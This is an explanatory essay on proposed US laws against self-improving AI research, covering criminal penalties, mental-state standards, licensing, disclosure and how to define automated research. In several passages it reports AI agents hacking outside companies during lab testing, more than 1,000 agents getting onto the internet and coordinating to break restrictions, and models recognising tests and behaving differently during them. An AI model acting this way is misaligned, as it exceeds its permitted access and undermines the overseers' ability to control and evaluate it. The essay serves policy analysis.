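# Regulating self-improving AI research: criminal penalties, or disclosure and independent monitoring

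## Self-improving AI research and the legal tools for regulating it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, including writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. If it goes far enough, it could become recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already use their own models for much of this work, and several want to automate all of it.

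Some US lawmakers want to make it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to build AI that can automate AI research. Others would leave the research legal but require companies to report how much of it AI performs and to let outside scientists check. As of December 4, 2026, none of the major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer. Both approaches require distinguishing ordinary use of software from dangerous automation, which is hard to do in the daily work of an AI laboratory.

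### The work of AI research

A typical advance starts when a researcher suspects, for example, that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. An engineer writes code to test the idea, and the team trains two small models, one with the change and one without, on expensive chips for hours or days. The team then evaluates both models, interprets the difference, and decides whether to include the change in the next large training run.

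*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for engineering, especially coding. Developers were also using language models to filter training data and grade other models' answers, which had once required human judgement. One participant from a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

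AI has since begun running experiments. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an unusually detailed account of this. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these multiples as real-world training gains, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between the models and a skilled person is more reliable because both had the same task.

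People still have the advantage in choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions, picked because the researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. The 20% figure matters more to whether AI could run a research programme, because a model that replaced the researcher would have to match the good decisions as well as catch the bad ones.

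### Assistance, AI-led research and the closed loop

People use the phrase "self-improving AI" for three different arrangements. In AI-assisted research, a person decides what to do and how, and a model supplies code or analysis on request. In AI-led research, a person sets the goal and supervises, while the model picks the method and does most of the work. In a closed loop, AI systems decide what to build, build it, and pass the job to the successor, with no person involved. Only the closed loop is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the full sense.

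An Anthropic project from April 2026 shows how much research AI can carry out while still depending on people for part of the process. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance had a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between them in a week, while Anthropic reported that the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

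Based on the companies' published figures, a statute that covered only a working closed loop would not yet apply to anyone. Broadening it to cover AI assistance with research would bring in nearly every technical team in the industry.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most familiar number is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Code share is also a poor measure of who is in charge, because an engineer may direct and review every change without typing any of the code.

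In September the company tried something closer to the point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), much like the ratings for self-driving cars. A Chinese technology site gave the details in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. By this measure, in August 2026:

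- Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.
- AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.
- Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is the most striking result and the one that most needs an outside check, because Anthropic chose the task list and its own model did the grading. The company says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures.

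Even if AI does a large share of the research, AI may not be improving faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its research was going significantly faster with AI's help, though not yet twice as fast as it would without it (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). By November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it credited much of the change to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The two estimates measure different things, since Anthropic compared its research with and without AI assistance, while METR compared one year's progress with the next.

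Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret because its statements partly conflict. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor behind its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that RSI here means AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. Because scientists still do the designing, this is assistance or AI-led research,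 well short of a closed loop. The looser meaning removes some of the conflict between the two statements, but outsiders do not have the data to resolve the rest.

Forecasts of fully automated AI research cluster around the next few years. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, a view he called reluctant (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). A simple trend model from METR projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, a slightly lower bar than full automation.

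### The feared explosion, and the main reason for doubt

The fear of self-improving AI goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues describe the modern version, in which AI does a growing share of AI research until it does all of it. Each generation of models then builds the next one faster, and if nothing holds the process back, capabilities grow extremely quickly.

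Self-improving AI research would be harder for people to understand, because AI systems would produce more of it, in forms that are hard for humans to read, and leave less time to review it. Everyone, from the company's own staff to legislators, would also have less time to notice a dangerous ability and react. Both problems could develop out of public view, since developers use new models internally before they release them. A model with goals that its makers did not intend might also pass those goals to its successor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

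Sceptics reply that research takes more than thinking, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 40%, coding ten times faster makes the project about 2.2 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem, when Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

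Even people who expect rapid automation disagree about how much this slows progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from the company's best model, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Anthropic also estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that estimate; its author guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right, a doubling is near, rather than a long way off as Anthropic's estimate implies.

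The research organisation Forethought has a more basic answer to the bottleneck argument, that the waiting time is not fixed. Better algorithms have historically let the same chips do more training runs and experiments. If AI finds such improvements, progress could keep accelerating without new hardware. Whether it does depends on how quickly the improvements get harder to find. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, list diminishing returns and limited compute as reasons full automation might only sustain the current pace. They add that gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

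Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether to expect rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues concluded that each camp could fit new evidence to its own assumptions, so more data may not settle the disagreement soon. Participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. A case for legislation can most safely rest on this claim, which is weaker than a prediction that an explosion will happen.

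### What brought the subject to lawmakers

Two events in July 2026 turned a concern among specialists into a political issue. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, during testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the shock of the breach, which led the company to pause its model training. Anthropic then acknowledged that Claude models had hacked three companies during its tests. According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), both developers had been running the models without safeguards that they apply to public versions.

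These incidents happened before release, inside the companies, where automated AI research also takes place. That makes them relevant to regulating RSI, although none of them was RSI and no model was building a successor. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the public would miss internal deployment, a company's use of a model within its own business.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*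 points out that the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause.

The Institute for Progress found three claims behind the request: that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. It judged that the claim about timing has empirical support, though uncertain, while the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The letter offers little justification for any of them. Its request does not favour either prison terms or disclosure over the other.

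### The legal tools

A crime is an act that the state punishes through prosecution. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a person who is convicted may go to prison. A court can also convict a company, but can only fine it or restrict what it does. A civil penalty is money that a person or company must pay the government for breaking a rule. It carries no prison term, and the government usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not happened.

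Under licensing, an activity is illegal until a regulator approves it, so the company must make its case before starting work. A reporting duty, or mandatory disclosure, leaves the activity legal but requires the company to give specified facts to a regulator, an auditor or the public. In an audit, someone outside the company checks those facts, or checks the company's conduct against a standard. Independent monitoring is broader and can be continuous. It gives people the company does not control access to its systems, records or staff.

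These tools overlap in practice. Legislators often attach civil penalties to reporting duties, and knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is already a crime, so a disclosure law would be backed by some criminal penalties from the start. The two camps disagree about whether the research itself should be an offence, or only hiding it.

A criminal statute normally also specifies a mental state, meaning what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded. The table applies the usual American categories to a case where a company trains a model that turns out to be able to do AI research alone.

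| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defendant meant to bring the result about | Managers set out to build such a model |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | Early tests had revealed the ability, and managers carried on |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Staff warned that the ability was likely, and managers went ahead without testing |
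| Negligence | The defendant missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody thought to test, though a careful developer would have |
| Strict liability | The act alone; no mental state is necessary | The model has the ability |

The required mental state matters more here than for most crimes, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A law that required intent would not cover a team that produced a banned capability by accident, while strict liability would cover even a team that had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts are wary of strict liability when the sentence is long. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to read strict liability into a firearms law with a ten-year maximum sentence, partly because the penalty was so severe. Congress can still impose strict liability in such cases,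 but it has to do so clearly.

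## What the proposed criminal laws would punish, and whom

The most severe proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. It would also ban any system with an ability that could lead to superintelligence, and the first such ability on its list is automating AI research. For companies already automating their research, this second ban matters more than the ban on superintelligence itself.

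Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but Casar has already proposed bringing part of it back.

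The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from September 3, cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its pledge. Casar added that letting companies set rules based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

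### The forbidden acts

Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason criticises the bill but describes its wording closely. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The ban would cover internal deployment as well as public release.

Each verb in the proposed laws covers a different group of people. "Develop" covers the company and its technical staff, and "fund" covers financial backers who may never have seen the model. "Possess" could cover anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a ban on possession could apply to a university, a small business or a hobbyist.

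A ban on possession would also cover models that already exist. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, which would protect a company that built a model before the law took effect. But Congress could still punish the company for keeping the model afterwards, because continued possession would be a new act.

The bill would pause advanced AI systems based on the computing power used to train them, rather than their abilities. It covers systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform that many in 29 days. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Casar stressed that the bill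 would not pause all AI.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the president staffed it. An administration that disliked the pause would have a reason to staff the department quickly, and Congress could prolong the pause by withholding money.

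After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill's licensing system would operate alongside the outright bans.

A developer would find it much easier to obey the pause than the ban on precursor traits. Companies budget for chips and electricity months ahead, so they know before a run starts whether it will cross 10^25 operations, but they cannot be certain what abilities the model will have. Whether a prosecutor can prove the required mental state would therefore rarely decide a case about the pause, but it could decide most cases about traits.

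### Prison terms and the corporate death penalty

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti reports that the maximum prison term would apply "in some cases". The penalties would cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause and prohibitions. Circumvention might include splitting one large training run into two that each stayed just under the threshold.

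The bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, according to Reason. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk, not that anyone wanted a banned system or knew that one existed. Attempts would probably be different, since American courts generally require proof that a person charged with an attempt intended to commit the crime.

The sponsors describe the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Federal statutes support this only in part:

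| Offence | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority (Atomic Energy Act) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme (federal criminal code) | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Violating the bans in S. 5493 | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

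The bill matches the second offence, but the sentence for building a bomb is much harsher. The nuclear laws also require prosecutors to prove more. A person has to knowingly take part in developing the weapon, and the Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon largely by its principal purpose, so an engineer who builds a power reactor has not built a weapon. S. 5493 defines its forbidden systems by what they can do, not their purpose, so a company that wanted only a better coding assistant could still produce a forbidden system.

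"Corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve or taking away its right to operate. The sponsors do not explain in their summary which they intend. One way to impose the penalty would be for the new department to revoke a federal charter it had granted. Banking law already has a similar process. When a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the federal regulator must open proceedings on whether to end the bank's charter, and must consider factors such as whether senior officers were involved.

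The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how hard such a penalty is to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and within months the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then, little of the firm was left. If courts misread the mental state that S. 5493 requires, a successful appeal could free a prisoner but might not revive a dissolved company.

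### One training run and four defendants

Suppose a company has every approval it needs and trains a new model to write software. A forecast written before the run gives a 30% chance that the model will be able to do AI research without help. The chief executive reads the forecast and approves the run without ordering extra tests. The researcher who designs the training method has not seen the forecast and expects an ordinary coding model. An investor pays for part of the run, and a customer receives a copy to use on its own servers. A month later, routine tests show that the model can do AI research without help.

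Nobody wanted this result. We assume that the ability is a precursor trait under the bill and consider only what each person did before the test results arrived.

| Defendant and act | If the law requires intent | If it requires knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive (develop) | Not guilty; the aim was a coding model | Not guilty; a 30% chance is far from practical certainty | Probably guilty, having read the forecast and ordered no tests |
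| Researcher (develop) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the researcher was unaware of the risk |
| Investor (fund) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Depends on whether the company had shared the forecast |
| Customer (possess) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the company had passed on a warning |

The executive is the only one whose guilt clearly depends on the choice of standard. Under a recklessness standard, the executive would still have a defence, because the risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A jury would weigh the 30% chance and the harm that might follow against the reasons for the run and any precautions. Jurors can judge drivers or surgeons against well-known standards of care, but AI developers have few such standards, so it is harder to predict what a jury would excuse.

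If the researcher had written the forecast, it would prove that they knew of the risk, and continuing the work might look like disregard for it. Their best defence would be that they had warned the person with authority to stop the run. Under a recklessness standard, an employee who looks for dangers can therefore be more exposed to liability than a colleague who doesn't.

The investor's liability depends largely on how broadly courts read "fund". The word easily covers paying for a particular training run. It fits buying shares on a stock exchange less well, because the money usually goes to another shareholder rather than the company. An investor who received the forecast and then paid for the run would be in much the same position as the executive.

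A knowledge requirement would protect people from punishment for accidentally creating a banned system, but not for what they do after learning the test results. If the executive then keeps the model on the company's servers, the company knowingly possesses a banned system. The researcher would be knowingly developing it by continuing to improve it, and the investor would be knowingly funding it by paying the next instalment. If the company tells the customer what the tests found, the customer cannot claim ignorance while keeping the copy.

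The law would therefore need to specify what people must do when they discover a forbidden ability. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens offer an example. A clinical laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample must report it and generally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to an authorised laboratory. Similarly, according to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But the summary includes no immunity for a company that reports its own model, so reporting a discovery could amount to admitting to a crime.

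### The company's guilt and its employees' guilt

A company can be guilty even when most of its employees are innocent. Under ordinary federal law, it is criminally responsible for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the executive in the example was reckless, a court could attribute that recklessness to the company. The company might then be dissolved as a penalty, and the researcher would lose their job despite having committed no crime.

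Some courts have gone further and treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court relied partly on this theory to uphold a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. At an AI company, one employee might know a test result while another knows that such a result meets the legal definition of a banned system. Prosecutors could argue that the company knew it had a banned system, even though neither employee did. Other courts have been sceptical of this theory, especially where a crime requires a dishonest purpose.

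It is much harder to convict a senior manager for what someone else did. The best-known exception is *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to break the law, because he had the authority to correct the problem. But the offence was a misdemeanour, and he was fined $250. Courts are wary of strict liability for crimes that carry long sentences, so prosecutors under S. 5493 would probably have to show what each executive knew.

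### The dispute over recklessness

The Reason article objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This concern is reasonable, because training a frontier model always carries some chance of unexpected abilities, and responsible developers are especially aware of it. If that awareness were nearly enough to prove guilt, a jury would decide whether the research was lawful or a felony by judging afterward whether the risk had been worth taking.

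One argument for the bill is that if the law required knowledge, a company could reduce its risk of prosecution by testing its models less. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks in 2026 to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had found a way onto the internet and were coordinating to break the company's restrictions, so it could truthfully have denied knowing about this during that time.

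Courts already have a partial remedy in the doctrine of wilful blindness. They treat people as knowing a fact if those people believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court stressed that this is narrower than recklessness. The doctrine would cover an executive who cancelled a test to avoid seeing the result, but probably not one who read a 30% forecast and never thought of ordering a test.

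Federal law already combines recklessness with a long sentence, as S. 5493 would. Under the aircraft sabotage statute, a person who wilfully interferes with a flight crew, with reckless disregard for human life, faces up to 20 years. That precedent gives the sponsors limited support, because interfering with a flight crew is wrong in itself, whereas the executive in the example chose to train a coding model, which was lawful unless the model turned out to have a prohibited ability.

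The case for punishing recklessness is strongest when a forbidden ability is rare and clearly dangerous. A company that ignored signs that its next model could help design biological weapons would have little excuse. The case is much weaker for automated AI research, because the ability may already be widespread. As Reason points out, the sponsors said in a September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, any executive who had read the release would know that current models have a banned trait.

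Requiring knowledge instead of recklessness would therefore do little to narrow this part of the bill. The ban may cover systems already in use, which is a larger problem that a stricter mental-state requirement cannot fix. Congress could keep the recklessness standard and still protect careful developers by listing required tests and treating a company that ran them and acted on the results as having taken only justifiable risks.

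### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a different set of crimes. As of September 29, 2026, he was planning to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act and had shared a summary with CNBC, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The offences are therefore public only in outline, and their reach would depend on statutory wording that is not yet public.

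Khanna would outlaw recursively self-improving models and any model that, without human involvement, rewrites its central goals or its containment and shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and auditors placed inside each company would report to it. By contrast, Sanders and Casar would make their ban on superintelligence permanent.

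In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed similar licensing in a model bill that would have required developers to get a federal permit to train the riskiest systems.

Khanna's summary describes two main crimes for people inside companies. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, as would people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Both crimes involve a specific action that the person could usually recognise at the time. A worker knows whether a shutdown control is on, and a manager can check whether a model has a licence, without either having to predict what a model will be able to do after training.

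In the example, the executive and the researcher would not have committed either of these offences by training a model that turned out to be too capable, provided the run was licensed and its safeguards stayed on. The executive would commit an offence only by knowingly deploying the model without authorisation. The investor would face neither charge, and the customer could be charged only for knowingly deploying an unauthorised model. Much of the burden would move from the criminal courts to the agency, which would have to decide whether the company could keep the model and on what terms.

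A company that trained a dangerous model without a licence and never deployed it would break the licensing rules but not clearly commit either of the two crimes. This gap matters because much of the danger from self-improving AI could arise before release, and it is unclear whether "deploy" includes internal use.

The offence of disabling safeguards could also be too broad. Engineers turn off logging for ordinary reasons, such as fixing a fault or keeping logs from filling a disk. In Stan's account, "knowingly" applies to deployment but not to disabling safeguards. A sensible statute would require proof that the employee knew the system was a required safeguard and had no permission to disable it. Otherwise, a careless technician could face the same charge as a manager hiding an experiment.

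Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroyed civilian populations. US federal law has no general offence of that name, so Congress would have to write one, including the mental state it requires. This provision would apply after a catastrophe, and prosecutors could charge many such cases under existing homicide laws. The crimes of disabling safeguards and deploying without permission are more relevant to research on self-improving AI, because prosecutors could bring charges before anyone was hurt.

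### Tennessee's felony for training AI

Tennessee's legislature has already considered making one kind of AI training a serious crime. In December 2025, state senator Becky Massey introduced Senate Bill 1493, which in its original form made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. The bill concerned chatbots, not self-improving AI research. Class A felonies in Tennessee include second-degree murder and carry 15 to 60 years in prison.

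The same penalty applied to training AI to have much more ordinary features. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes a clause against training AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Other clauses covered training a system to provide emotional support or act as a companion. The article argues that this described the basic design of most modern chatbots, and that developers cannot teach a model to converse naturally without including some conversations in which someone seeks comfort.

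Massey's bill required knowledge, a stricter standard than the recklessness in S. 5493, but this offered developers little protection because a company that trains a chatbot to talk like a person knows it is doing so. It would have protected a team whose model picked up a human manner by accident, but almost nobody builds chatbots that way. As with automated research, the forbidden act was described too broadly for a strict mental-state requirement to make up for it.

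The bill also let people harmed by a prohibited system sue for their losses and for $150,000 in liquidated damages, a fixed sum they could claim without proving the size of the harm. Courts could order a company to stop operating the system and retrain it. These civil remedies suited the wrong better than prison did because they focused on the injured person and the faulty product, but they depended on the same broad definitions.

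The legislature passed the bill on April 30, 2026, and sent it to the governor on May 11, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025). The page lists three amendments but summarizes only the bill as introduced, and its record ends with the delivery to the governor, so it does not show whether Tennessee enacted the Class A felony. Under the state's constitution, a bill becomes law without a signature unless the governor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays.

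The episode is weak evidence that legislators will imprison developers for how they train models, since the original felony may not have survived the amendments. It is better evidence that a bill of this type can pass a legislature in under five months. Critics of S. 5493 may point to its poor prospects in Congress, but states can act separately. A state criminal law could also affect companies outside the state, because developers usually train one model for the whole country.

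### Casar's "skinny bill"

Casar has since turned to a narrower proposal. On November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, Reason reports. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" on RSI in the new Congress and suggested it might win some Republican support.

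Casar described a restriction that would last "until we have better control on the situation". That sounds closer to Khanna's conditional ban than to the permanent one in S. 5493. But when the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. That bill is an awkward model for a law on RSI alone, because it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. It would restrict RSI mainly through the precursor trait that covers "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

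If Casar copied that trait into a separate bill, the statute would be short but very broad. It would ban a closed loop, and it might also ban a model that could do a large share of the research while people still chose the goals and checked the results. Casar could narrow the bill by banning only the closed loop. No developer appears to have one yet, so such a law would punish no one at first, but it would warn companies not to close the loop.

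Under S. 5493, the new department would review companies' plans before they began development. If the skinny bill kept the crime but dropped the department, companies would have no specialist regulator to ask about their plans in advance. They would have to work out the limits from the statute, and the first binding interpretation might come from a judge in a criminal trial.

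## How a law can define the research it targets

Casar's "skinny bill" could affect one company or thousands, depending on how it defines the research it forbids. Lawmakers have three main ways to define it. A capability definition covers any system that can do certain things, whether or not anyone uses it to do them. An activity definition covers what a developer does, especially how much of the work goes ahead without a human decision. A quantitative definition covers whatever exceeds a threshold for a measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model or the speed at which a company's models improve. S. 5493 uses capabilities to define its permanent bans and computing power to define its temporary pause.

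### What a system can do

Reason reports that S. 5493 defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes an ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and apparently resisting shutdown. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that names "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities the bill would outlaw.

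The research trait is worded broadly and vaguely. "Capacity" means that a model could be illegal even if nobody had ever used it for research. "Automate" could mean doing the whole process or any part of it, and most programming tools automate some part. "Greatly" is not defined by a number or a baseline, so it is unclear whether it covers a tool that doubles one engineer's output but barely changes how fast the company's models improve.

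Accounts of the bill also differ on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary and Cappelletti's description of the bill at its introduction both include systems capable of disempowering humanity. The summary also includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Cappelletti otherwise mentions only systems that exceed human cognitive ability.

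Whether the law says "match or exceed" or only "exceed" matters because matching humans is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could use that remark as evidence under the first wording, but it would prove little under the second.

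American law has defined objects by their capacity before. A commenter in the forum thread *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome* quotes the former federal ban on large-capacity magazines, which covered devices that held more than 10 rounds or could readily be converted to do so. Sanders and Casar's phrase about easy modification works similarly. But nobody has a measure of "greatly accelerate" comparable to the number of rounds, which an inspector can count.

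The main advantage of a capability definition is that it can apply before any harm occurs. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because nobody could enforce such a rule until it was too late. The essay recommends clear thresholds for concrete precursors, as in nuclear treaties. S. 5493 names precursors, as the essay recommends, but sets no threshold, at least for research.

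Someone also has to test for the capability. A model's score depends on the tools, time and computing power that testers give it, so the same model can fail a test in March and pass it in September because someone has written better software around it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. If a high score made a model illegal, its developer would have a reason to prefer weak tests.

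### What researchers do

Anthropic's automation index already grades research by activity, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. Levels below AL3 cover light assistance at most. At AL3, as Pistillo and colleagues explain, agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. AI leads the work at AL4 and has full autonomy at AL5.

A statute could borrow this scale and, for example, require a permit for AL4 work and forbid AL5. Nevada law similarly defines an autonomous vehicle by levels 3, 4 and 5 of the self-driving scale. Such a rule would not restrict ordinary coding assistance, and it would be easier to obey than a ban on capabilities, since managers can usually tell whether staff or agents are choosing the experiments.

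Deciding what to grade is difficult. A car's level depends on its design, but a laboratory does thousands of tasks at different levels. If the law graded each task, a script that tries different training settings overnight and keeps the best one might count as AL5. If it graded the company's average, the company could lower its score by having people do more of the routine tasks.

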